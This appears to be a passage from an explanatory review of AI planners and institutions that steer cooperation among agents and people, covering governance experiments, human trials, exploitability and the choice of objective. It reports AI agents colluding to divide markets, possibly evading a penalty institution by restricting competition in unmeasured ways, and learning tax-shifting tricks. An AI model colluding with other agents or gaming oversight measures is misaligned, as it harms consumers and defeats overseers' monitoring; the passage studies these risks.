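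Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs without governance and in 5.6 per cent of 90 runs with the institution. But the institution reduced average collusion only from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, so much of it continued in a milder form. A written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference.

The institution also sent firms a notice every round about their status and the penalties they faced. Some of the improvement may have come from these reminders rather than the fines, and the comparison with a fixed written ban cannot rule this out. The researchers measured collusion by how far the firms had divided the markets, which is also what the institution punished. Firms that found another way to restrict competition could therefore have avoided penalties and appeared not to collude.

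### Would people respond in the same way?

Baumann's planner needs to predict each player's next learning step, but nobody has a formula for how a person learns. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, avoided this problem by training neural networks to imitate people. They trained a planner on these imitations and tested it on new people.

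In their game, a planner shares out a common pool among four players, who each decide how much to return. The returned amount grows by 40 per cent. The researchers compared the learned planner with fixed rules in 160 groups. When everyone received an equal share, people tended to keep their money and the pool soon ran out. When shares depended on how much each person had returned, some players fell into poverty and dropped out, and no game ended with all four still taking part.

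Players earned about 150 per cent more under the learned planner than under the better of these rules, with less inequality. The planner briefly shut out players who returned little, and adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. About two-thirds of its games lasted all 40 rounds, and in just over half of those, all four players were still active.

A planner can also influence people without paying them. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to recommend which members of a group should be connected. Groups with this planner ended at 77.7 per cent cooperation, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose connections never changed. Unlike earlier methods, the planner did not cut defectors off from cooperators.

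Both results come from games with few possible moves, for which the researchers could train a planner in simulation. The people also had little reason to outwit it. Baumann's planner would be easier to exploit, because it pays for cooperation only while cooperation is uncommon. Suppose it pays 1.5 points for each act of cooperation until a person cooperates in nine rounds out of ten, then stops. With a partner who always cooperates, someone who cooperates every time earns 3 points a round. Someone who cooperates in only eight rounds out of ten keeps receiving the payment, so they earn 4.5 points when they cooperate and 4 when they don't, an average of 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.4. The simple learners in the experiments could not plan this, but people can. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated economy in which even artificial agents learned to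 shift income between tax years to pay less tax.

People may also reject an arrangement they resent, even when doing so leaves them worse off, as Hilbe and colleagues' students did when a program took most of the gains. Understanding the rules seems to help. Koster and colleagues wrote a simpler version of their planner that people could understand, and it worked as well as the original and was more popular. But popularity in a short paid game is weak evidence of how people would feel if a planner controlled part of their wages.

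The mechanisms in *CoopEval* require less knowledge about the participants, because the rules are public and each party works out its own response. People already use all four mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people gave more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity, so reputation may suit people better than it suits language models. Contracts are less dependable because they require something that both sides value and can transfer, and because a person with a weak agent could sign away most of the gain without noticing, as users in Project Deal might have done.

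Reporting and sanctions can also remove participants by mistake. If the participant is an agent, its user loses some business, but a person may lose their livelihood. People would expect to see the evidence against them and to be able to appeal to someone other than the program that judged them. Reviewing evidence and hearing appeals takes time, during which fast agents can do more damage.

### Who counts in the total

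Someone also has to decide what the planner should maximise. Baumann used the sum of the players' payoffs, which counts 3 points each the same as 6 for one player and none for the other. In the Coin Game, the total could rise while one agent lost. Koster and colleagues also maximised a total, and the greater equality was a by-product. Another planner in the review by Tacchetti and colleagues maximised the product of economic output and equality, while an earlier one was trained to win players' votes. Each choice favours some people over others, and Baumann notes that agents with different ideas of fairness may fail to cooperate even when they know all the payoffs.

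Whoever chooses the planner's objective, *V*, gains a good deal of power. Baumann's planner could add or remove up to 3 points per player in each round, as much as a player earns from mutual cooperation. Its learning rule works for any *V*, so a company could replace total welfare with its own revenue, and the planner would steer people towards that just as efficiently. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that even well-meant systems of this kind can have harmful side effects if nobody understands how they work.

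Leaving people out of the planner's total can do as much harm as choosing a selfish goal. In the earlier example of two sellers, keeping prices high counts as cooperating. If the planner counts only the sellers, each unit of cooperation adds 2 points to the total, so the rule raises the payment for high prices. If it also counts buyers, each unit of cooperation subtracts 1 point, so the same rule pays sellers to undercut each other.

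The other mechanisms can also help a cartel. Repetition lets sellers punish a price cut, a reputation system shows them who made it, and a mediator can set everyone's price. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their work could assist collusion. Two restaurant assistants could sign a contract that makes either one give the other 1.5 points if it hoards tables. That would benefit diners, but two sellers could use the same contract to penalise discounts. To tell these uses apart, a court or marketplace would have to consider how the contract affects people who never signed it.
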